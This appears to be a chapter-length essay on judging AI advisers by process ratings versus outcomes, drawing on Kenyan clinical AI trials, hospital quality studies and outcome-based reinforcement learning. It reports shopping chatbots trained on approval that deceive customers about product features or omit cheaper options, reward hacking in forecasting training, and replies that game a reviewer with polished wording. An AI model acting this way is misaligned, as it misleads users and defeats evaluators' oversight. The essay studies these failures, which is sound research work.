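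An answer key can also introduce outcome bias if it depends on the final result. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* describes a test of several AI advisers on the records of 800 Open University students. At four points in a course, each adviser chose whether to leave a student alone or to step in, for example with a reminder or a call from a tutor. A fixed rule set the correct answer, using the student's final result. For a student who has a score of 62, hands work in on time and rarely uses the course website, the right advice under the rule is to do nothing if she later passes and to send her study material if she later fails. The adviser sees the same facts in both cases, so the same recommendation can be right or wrong under the key depending on something that had not happened yet. A simple prediction program matched the key at least 99.4% of the time when it could see the final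 results. Without them, it matched 89.9% of the time at the last of the four points.

A drawback of hiding the result, as Hedden's argument implies, is that a doctor who misreads the woman's symptoms can't learn from her diagnosis. The employer can mostly fix this by showing him the result after he hands in his score. He may then revise the score, but only by pointing to something in the frozen record that he misjudged, and the employer keeps both scores. If his second scores are lower after almost every bad result and higher after almost every good one, the employer has a reason to trust the first set.

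### Why a rating needs fewer cases

One way to see the gain is to compare recovery to a very poor reviewer who approves 70% of good advice and 60% of poor advice. Suppose one chatbot recommends A, the better option, to 80% of its patients and B to the rest, while another recommends each to half. Their patients' recovery rates will be 68% and 65%. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula to show how many cases from each chatbot an evaluator needs to detect the difference between the chatbots.

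| Judge | Approves A | Approves B | Approval rates of the two chatbots | Cases needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 80% and 50% | 36 |
| Reviewer who is right 75% of the time | 75% | 25% | 65% and 50% | 167 |
| The patient's recovery | 70% | 60% | 68% and 65% | about 3,880 |

A reviewer who is wrong a quarter of the time can get as much evidence from 167 conversations as from more than 3,800 outcomes. A reviewer who is right only 55% of the time would need more than 4,000 conversations, so the advantage disappears. These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are random. If he wrongly believes that B is better, reading more conversations will only make him more confident in the wrong answer.

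Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, did this calculation for heart attacks. They compared how well death rates and process measures could reveal which hospitals gave better care. Process measures count how many patients receive treatments that work. Randomised trials had shown that aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors each reduce deaths after a heart attack. Mant and Hicks estimated that giving all of these to every suitable patient would cut the death rate from 30% to about 14%.

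They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients, each admitting 450 people with heart attacks a year. Hospital A uses none of the treatments, and 30% of its patients die. Hospital B uses them to some extent, and fewer of its patients die.

| Deaths at hospital B | Use of the treatments at hospital B | Data needed to tell the hospitals apart by deaths | Data needed to tell them apart by treatments |
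|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 56% | 1 year (450 patients each) | under 2 weeks (12 patients each) |
| 25% | 31% | 3 years (1,350 patients each) | 27 patients each |
| 29% | about 6% | 73 years | 4 months |

A gap in treatment is diluted when measured by deaths. Full treatment lowers the death rate by 16 percentage points, so a gap of about six points in treatment produces a gap of only about one point in deaths. By the earlier formula, detecting a gap one-sixth as wide takes more than thirty times as many patients.

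Comparing treatments takes as little as four months because hospital A uses none at all. If A treated half of its patients and B about six percentage points more, the same formula gives roughly 1,000 patients at each hospital, or a little over two years. Comparing deaths would still take about 59 years. Other assumptions favour death rates. Mant and Hicks started from a high death rate and added the treatments' effects together, both of which probably overstate the benefit of good care. If only 11% of untreated patients died, as in some of the trials, full treatment would save about 5 in 100 instead of 16.

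Mant and Hicks also point out that a hospital that learns it gives too few patients aspirin knows what to change, whereas one that learns only that its death rate is high still has to find out why. They admit that their comparison leaves out parts of care that no one had tested in trials, such as the skill of the team that responds when a patient's heart stops. If these matter a great deal, death rates are more useful than the table suggests.

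### An AI aid in Kenyan clinics

Evaluators of medical AI face the same choice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a tension between measures that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and measures such as deaths, which matter more to patients but also depend on many other things.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI paid for the study and collaborated on it with Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, read their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who could still overrule it. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half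 of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025.

To rate the care, 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, but not how the patient fared. They did not know about the tool or which clinicians had it. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as an error. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The absolute figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

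Eight days after the visit, Penda called patients to ask how they were. Of those who had seen a clinician with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those who had seen a clinician without it. The gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.234), and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 24,000 answers in each group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000. The answers therefore can't show whether the tool was useful.

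In one of the results, patients whose clinicians gave them inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that the first group was satisfied because they got the medicine they expected. An evaluator who treated seeking care elsewhere as a sign of failure would have rated the poorer prescribing as better.

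The physicians often disagreed with each other. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa for whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If half the visits contained errors, two reviewers who were each right 75% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of 0.25. So the physicians were perhaps about as reliable as the middle reviewer in the table of chatbots, who was reliable enough to detect a moderate difference with a few thousand ratings.

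A later randomised trial in the same network found the same pattern. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Experts reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08). That estimate favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and is so wide that the trial could reliably detect only a drop of about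 38% or more in the odds.

Advice that turns out well also attracts attention. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits an AI tool with making her refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Many heart murmurs in children are harmless. If this one had been, the referral would have been just as sensible, but it probably would not have made the news.

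Poor advice is less likely to be noticed when it does no harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI aid in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where 7.8% of visits included actively harmful recommendations, most often for unsuitable drugs. Clinicians at least partly followed them in 59% of those visits, or about 46 of every 1,000 visits overall. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result, so an evaluator who looked only at outcomes would have found nothing wrong. Checking the advice against local guidelines might not have helped much either, because the advice agreed with them in 99% of cases.

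Penda's safety reports are an example of a review that starts from the harm. Its quality team examined 12 reports from the ten weeks of the 2025 study, including two deaths, and concluded that the tool's alerts could have helped prevent both. One of the dead was a young adult with chest pain. The clinician did not have the tool, but it was running silently and produced several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs. If the alerts were right, failing to do that examination properly was a serious omission. But about 40% of visits in the group without the tool ended with a red alert that the clinician never saw, so a red alert alone is weak evidence of what went wrong. A reviewer who didn't know the outcomes would have had to pick this record out from many others with red alerts whose patients survived.

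### What reviewers can get wrong

Reviewers may share the adviser's blind spots. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, but GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer and o3 found 19% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes until one language model approved them, so another would naturally rate them well. The models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other, but this is only partly reassuring. A consistent reviewer will tend to agree with each of two erratic ones more often than they agree with each other, even if all three are wrong about the same things.

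Human experts can share a mistake too. According to Mant and Hicks, an earlier analysis had suggested that intravenous magnesium might help after a heart attack, but large trials later failed to support it. A process measure written after the analysis but before the trials would have given hospitals credit for a treatment that did not help. That would have been fair to the doctors who used magnesium, since the rating concerns what they could have known, but a bad guide for anyone deciding which hospital to copy.

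Reviewers may also favor polished writing. In the Kenyan study, the reviewing physicians saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (by the end, about 600 characters compared with 490). The largest improvement was a 32% drop in errors in taking the patient's history, where it is hardest to tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or didn't write down the answer. In the later trial, the experts preferred the treatment plans of clinicians with the tool, but there was no clear improvement in specific decisions such as when to prescribe antibiotics or malaria drugs. Those comparisons were small, with only 59 patients for the malaria drugs, so they could have missed an improvement.

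The student-advice test contains a clearer example of a judge favoring polished writing. Two of its advisers used GPT-4o to look up student records. One matched the answer key in 65% of cases on average and the other in 56%, but an AI judge gave the worse one the higher score, 0.818 against 0.743. The paper attributes this to the judge responding to well-formatted prose and being unable to tell whether a student needed help. The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The judge gave its highest score, 0.918, to a system that matched the key about 94% of the time, so it misranked only the two weakest advisers. The key also depended on final results, some figures differ between the paper's text and its tables, and the paper's only author works for the company that developed the winning approach. The safest conclusion is that a fluent explanation can raise an AI judge's score for a poor recommendation,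 which is a good reason for the doctor to list the options before he reads the chatbot's reply.

Seeing a recommendation may change how much evidence people require, even if it doesn't change their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. Some had no help. Some received a recommendation, with or without further explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others used a tool that let them explore the evidence but made no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to conclude that the theme was present.

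Two people can be equally accurate while applying different standards. Suppose half the sets contain the theme. One person finds 70% of the real themes and wrongly accepts 30% of the false ones. Another finds 85% and wrongly accepts 45%. Both are right 70% of the time, but the second person misses half as many real themes and accepts 50% more false ones. That difference would matter a great deal if they were judging a suspect's guilt. In the experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at it but no less affected by the recommendation. Nearly everyone was cautious to begin with, so a lower standard was not necessarily a worse one. Benk and Miller's participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and doctors may behave differently.

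A process rating of the conversation would also miss this shift, because it happens in the reader. To detect it, evaluators have to look at what users do with the advice and count each kind of mistake separately.

The most damaging objection is that the rated steps may not help anyone. A chatbot could learn to ask five questions, mention three uncertainties and recommend seeing a doctor without making its users better off. Comparisons of hospitals have not settled how well such steps predict results. A systematic review of 36 studies, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer care*, found contradictory evidence. In one study that checked patients' notes against a list of recommended steps, hospitals that followed the steps more closely had lower death rates, while another study found no such link. Some contradiction was likely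 even if the steps work, given how many years Mant and Hicks needed to tell two hospitals apart by their deaths.

### Checking ratings against results

The reply to all these objections is that we should trust process ratings only if they predict results over many cases. Thousands of recoveries can show whether a way of rating advice is any good.

The employer collects ratings for a large number of conversations and locks them before anyone knows the results. It then compares how often patients recovered after highly rated and poorly rated advice. Suppose half the conversations recommended A and half recommended B, and the doctor can tell them apart 75% of the time. Of the replies he approves, 75% will recommend A, so 67.5% of those patients will recover. Of the replies he rejects, 25% will recommend A, so 62.5% of those patients will recover. Detecting this 5-point gap takes about 1,425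 patients in each group, or 2,850 altogether. That is a large sample, but the employer can then use the doctor's ratings to compare new chatbots with about 167 conversations each, as long as they give the same kind of advice to the same kind of patient.

Patients with complicated problems probably get more questions and warnings from a good chatbot, and they also recover less often. If the employer lumps all patients together, careful advice may seem to do harm. To avoid this, the employer can compare patients with similar problems or adjust for facts recorded before the conversation. Better still, it can randomly assign patients to two chatbots whose ratings differ, which is close to what the Kenyan trial did with clinicians.

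The doctor can use the same records to check his probabilities in step three of the review. About 70% of the patients he gave a 70% chance of recovery should recover. If only 55% do, he is too optimistic, and he has probably been giving chatbots credit for the same optimism.

The employer should check each criterion separately, because the total score may predict results only because of one or two of them. If replies that ask about earlier treatments lead to no more recoveries than replies that don't, the employer can give that question fewer points. But with thirty criteria, one or two will seem to matter by chance, so the employer should confirm any change on new conversations. It also shouldn't drop the question about numbness just because the question has no visible effect on the average recovery rate, since a question that helps 80 people in 100,000 would raise that rate by less than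 a tenth of a percentage point.

A check can also be inconclusive, as in the Kenyan trial. Experts rated the care higher with the tool, and patients did about equally well with or without it, but the trial was too small to show whether the ratings were misleading or the benefit was only modest. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

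When a harm is rare, an evaluator can rely on evidence from other studies, as Mant and Hicks did. Large trials had already shown that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack, so Mant and Hicks only had to count who received it. Likewise, if good studies show that asking about numbness gets patients to a surgeon in time, the doctor can mark the chatbot down for not asking, without waiting for one of its users to be paralysed.

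## Training AI advisers on results

An employer with thousands of recorded recoveries could use them to train the chatbot as well as to check the doctor's ratings. Developers do this kind of training through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, each reply gets a number called a reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. A chatbot's reward often comes from people, or an AI model standing in for them, choosing which of two replies they prefer, usually before anyone has acted on either.

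### What approval rewards

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested customer approval as a reward for training chatbots to give shopping advice. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the features of the three on sale. The customer talks to the chatbots of two stores and says which gave better service. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. In a check on ten scenarios, its preference matched that of most human participants in all ten.

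The researchers also measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a television without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable television scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

After training on immediate approval, a small model (Llama-2-7B) received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the listing didn't give the resolution, and the customer bought the television. People who rate advice straight away are partly rating their own expectations, which a chatbot can raise without giving better advice.

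The main argument for training AI advisers on results is that results are harder to inflate than users' ratings. Praising a television, for example, does not change its resolution. For riskier advice, training on results works only if it averages out the effects of luck.

### A fair but noisy reward

Suppose a chatbot gives advice A to half of its back-pain patients and advice B to the other half, and 70% recover with A and 60% with B. The chatbot gets a reward of 1 for a recovery and 0 for a failure, and training makes the advice it gave more likely in proportion to the reward. A patient who recovers with B therefore moves the chatbot towards the worse advice. But A has the higher average reward, so over many patients the chatbot moves towards A.

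Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, the reward they would expect before knowing what the model will recommend. Here the baseline is 0.65.

push towards the advice given = reward − baseline

A recovery after A now gives a push of 0.35 and a failure gives −0.65, for an average of 0.05. The average for B is −0.05. The baseline favours neither treatment, since the gap between them is still 0.1, but it removes about 65% of the variance in each update. Training would need about 2,000 patients without the baseline, and about 700 with it, to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear push towards A. The trial also needed about 700, in two groups of 354, so training with the baseline uses the results about as efficiently as the trial but can't remove the luck in them.

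A better baseline would use facts from before the advice, as the earlier adjustment for length of pain did.

### Keeping only the winners

Luck biases training when a developer picks out successful conversations instead of averaging over all of them. Suppose option S always gains $1,000. Option R has a 10% chance of gaining $5,000 and otherwise loses $1,000, so it loses $400 on average. A chatbot recommends S to 500 savers and R to another 500.

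| Result | Savers who got S | Savers who got R |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Gain of 1 | 500 | 0 |
| Loss of 1 | 0 | 450 |
| Average | 1 | −0.4 |

The developer keeps only the conversations that ended with a gain above 2 and trains a model to imitate them. The old chatbot recommended R in all 50 of these, so the new model always recommends R. Its users lose 0.4 on average, whereas the old chatbot's users gained 0.3.

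More data would not help, because a million conversations filtered this way would still all recommend R. Starting with a more sensible chatbot would not help either. If it had recommended S to 990 savers and R to only ten, about one of the ten would have gained 5, and the developer would have kept that conversation and discarded the other 999.

If the developer had used every result as a reward, the same records would have taught the model to recommend S. With a baseline of 0.3, each S conversation gives a push of 0.7. An R conversation gives 4.7 one time in ten and −1.3 otherwise, for an average of −0.7. The filter caused the problem by removing the 450 losses.

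### Models that aim for a high return

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) found this fault in a family of models that includes the Decision Transformer. These models learn from records of past behaviour to predict which action came before a given return (the total reward). A user then asks for a high return, and the model does what usually preceded one in those records.

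In the paper's simplest example, the records contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among records that ended with exactly 1, two-thirds came from the safe action and one-third from that gamble. A model trained on these records and asked for a result of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

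Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about how the chance events turned out. A high return usually does not meet this condition. Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that reveal as little as possible about the chance events, then replaces each record's return with its group's average. In the savers example, every S conversation would have a return of 1 and every R conversation a return of −0.4, so a model asked for a return of 1 would recommend S.

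They also tested a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. At best, the model that aimed for a return won 57% of its games and ESPER won 81%. The first model did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them. An older method that estimates the average value of each action won 70% and matched ESPER on the gambling example, so the benefit comes from averaging and is not unique to ESPER. Each average in these tests covers only three training runs, and ESPER needs a decent model of how chance events unfold, which would be hard to build for careers or marriages.

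Later work has made this a general warning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that where luck matters, asking for a high return selects actions that occasionally do very well rather than actions that do well on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, extends the comparison to chatbots, because common ways of training them on human preferences can be read as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. The danger is small when the reward depends only on the text, as with the answer to a maths problem, but much larger for a pension recommendation, whose result depends on what markets do afterwards.

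Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that imitating successes is safe under some conditions. If each result is simply a success or a failure, a model that exactly imitates the successful conversations can't have a lower success rate than before. It may hardly improve, though. Of 50 patients who get A, 35 recover, and of 50 who get B, 30 recover. A model that imitates those 65 conversations recommends A 54% of the time, and the recovery rate rises from 65% to 65.4%. Russo proves that the relative gain always depends on how much the options' success rates vary:

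relative gain = (standard deviation of the options' success rates ÷ average success rate)²

In this example, that is (5 ÷ 65)², or about 0.6%. The developer would have to collect new conversations and repeat the process about 19 times before the model recommended A 95% of the time. Russo's result is about exact imitation. With few conversations, a developer could still teach the model the wrong lesson by chance.

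The guarantee covers amounts of money only if the developer turns them into successes and failures fairly. Russo's fair method is to rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, then count each conversation as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled result. A loss of 1 becomes 0, a gain of 1 becomes one-third and a gain of 5 becomes 1. The developer would then keep about 167 of the S conversations and 50 of the R conversations, and the new model would recommend S 77% of the time.

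A threshold is riskier but can work better. If the developer had kept every conversation with any gain, 500 of the 550 would have recommended S, or 91%. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which one reliably gave a reward of about 0.9 and the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Raising the threshold at first helped the model find the good option. Beyond a certain point, the model favoured options that were poor on average but occasionally gave very high rewards, and it became worse than before training.

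### Showing evaluators what might happen

Waiting for real results is slow, and exposing people to bad advice to see what happens would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences. After the conversation, the simulated customer makes a decision and a language model predicts what follows. The evaluator says which service was better only after that. In partial hindsight, the customer learns whether the product meets their requirement, while in oracle hindsight they get the full information.

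Researchers trained models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. With partial hindsight, the small shopping model's true score rose from −0.71 to 0.18, while its satisfaction rating fell from 0.97 to 0.41. The true score was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the consequences itself, so the gain did not require a much stronger simulator.

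The researchers then tested the shopping advice of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Half used a version trained on immediate approval, and half used one trained on partial hindsight.

| Measure | Approval training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
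| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate satisfaction did not indicate whether the advice was good or bad. They chose among imaginary products and the chatbot's replies were prewritten, so the exact figures may not apply to real shops, but the differences are large.

The evaluator sees only one simulated future for each reply, so outcomes are averaged only across the thousands of comparisons used in training. This matters little for advice about televisions, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The experiments mostly revealed hidden facts of this kind to evaluators, so they are good evidence that the method reduces misleading advice, but they don't test how well it handles luck.

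Comparisons that show only one future per option could go wrong where luck matters. Suppose option S always breaks even, while option T gains 2 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.2. An evaluator who sees one future for each will prefer T 90% of the time. Training will then favour T, because a preference does not record how large the loss was. If the evaluator saw 20 futures of T, there would be an 88% chance of seeing at least one loss of 20.

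Hindsight also leaves out the options that the customer didn't choose. Liang and colleagues report that a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when another had them for $770. The customer got the required feature and never learned about the cheaper machine, so nothing in the result counted against the chatbot.

### Training forecasters on questions that have resolved

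Prediction markets provide many real outcomes, and researchers have begun to train language models on them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, so over many questions it gets the highest reward by stating the true probability.

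That holds only if the training method keeps the rewards in proportion. GRPO, a popular method, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the division changes the rewards' proportions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model gives two forecasts, 70% and 90%.

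| | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average if the event happens | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reward minus group average if it doesn't | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Long-run average | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Long-run average after dividing by the standard deviation | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the division, training correctly favours the 70% forecast. The division turns every gap into 1 or −1, so a small win counts as much as a heavy loss. The overconfident forecast wins 70% of the time, so training now favours it.

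Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, using 10,000 invented questions whose true probabilities they knew. With the division, a very simple model learned to give the lowest possible probability when the true one was below 50% and the highest when it was above. Its stated probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points, against 0.2 points without the division. When they trained a real language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the errors were 29 points with the division and about 4 without.

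Turtel and colleagues saw the same overconfidence. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the answers. For a larger run, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 later questions, the model's error was 0.190, down from 0.215 before training. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024, had an error of 0.202, and the market had an error of 0.151. Training on results had therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

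Other projects change the training method. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and subtracts the average of four forecasts without dividing. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions to 52,000 generated ones. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model searches the web for evidence, and training on more than 2,100 resolved questions improved its calibration by 30–40%. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). That gap is too small, on so few questions, to show that it forecasts better, and on the usual scale both scores are worse than always saying 50%.

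A developer can avoid the noise in results by training on the market's probability instead. If that probability is 70%, the model is trained to predict 70%, whether or not the event happens. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training on results pushes a model towards extreme predictions, but a model trained only on market probabilities will struggle to surpass the market. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), models of three sizes trained on market probabilities all improved and then stopped at about the same level, probably because they relied on the same news summaries, some of which were wrong.

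### Rewarding the process instead

Training on results also leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Some of Turtel and colleagues' models drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for this. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking (earning the reward in unintended ways) and unfinished reasoning. The remedy was to train the model on examples of complete reasoning first.

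The reward could be a process rating instead of the result. By the earlier formula, the doctor who is right 75% of the time would need to rate only 12 replies of each kind to show reliably that A is better, while judging by recoveries would take 354 of each.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model this way. They had examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 questions, and found that attempts with errors in the process predicted the result about as often as attempts without them. The sample is small, because the 150 attempts share only 30 results.

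Their model works in stages. After each stage, another language model, which is not shown how the question resolved, rates the first model's search, evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. The rating becomes a reward between 0 and 1, except that fabricated facts, leaked results and other serious violations bring a reward of −1.

The results are promising but uneven. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, the error fell from 0.192 before this stage of training to 0.151 with one training algorithm and 0.176 with another. On 126 Polymarket questions, it fell from 0.162 to 0.147 and 0.160 respectively, which could easily be luck. The main comparison includes no copy of the model trained on results, so it doesn't establish which reward works better. Chai and colleagues also prove that ratings have the same average as results and less noise, but only if the ratings are calibrated,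 meaning that they match the result expected from each stage.

Training can destroy that match. The reviewer is 75% accurate on ordinary replies, but training reinforces whatever he approves, including replies he approves by mistake. Suppose 49% of a chatbot's replies recommend A, 49% recommend B plainly, and 2% recommend B with a polished list of uncertainties that he always approves. In each round, the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the approved replies.

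| Rounds of training | Replies recommending A | Replies approved | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 51% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 88% | 76% | 68.8% |
| 20 | 7% | 98% | 60.7% |

At first the training works, because most approved replies recommend A. But the polished replies multiply fastest and eventually make up most of the replies. By round 20, the reviewer approves almost everything and patients do worse than at the start. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot followed the same pattern, with customers who were highly satisfied but misled. AI judges that overlook broken reasoning when the answer looks right could be exploited in a similar way.

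Polished wording can influence ratings much more easily than it can influence patients' recoveries, so the developer could use ratings as the reward and recoveries to decide when to stop training. Detecting the fall from 68.8% to 60.7% would take about 540 patients on each version of the chatbot. That is practical as an occasional check, as long as the developer measures recovery directly, because a persuasive chatbot may also be able to improve patients' own reports of how the advice worked out.
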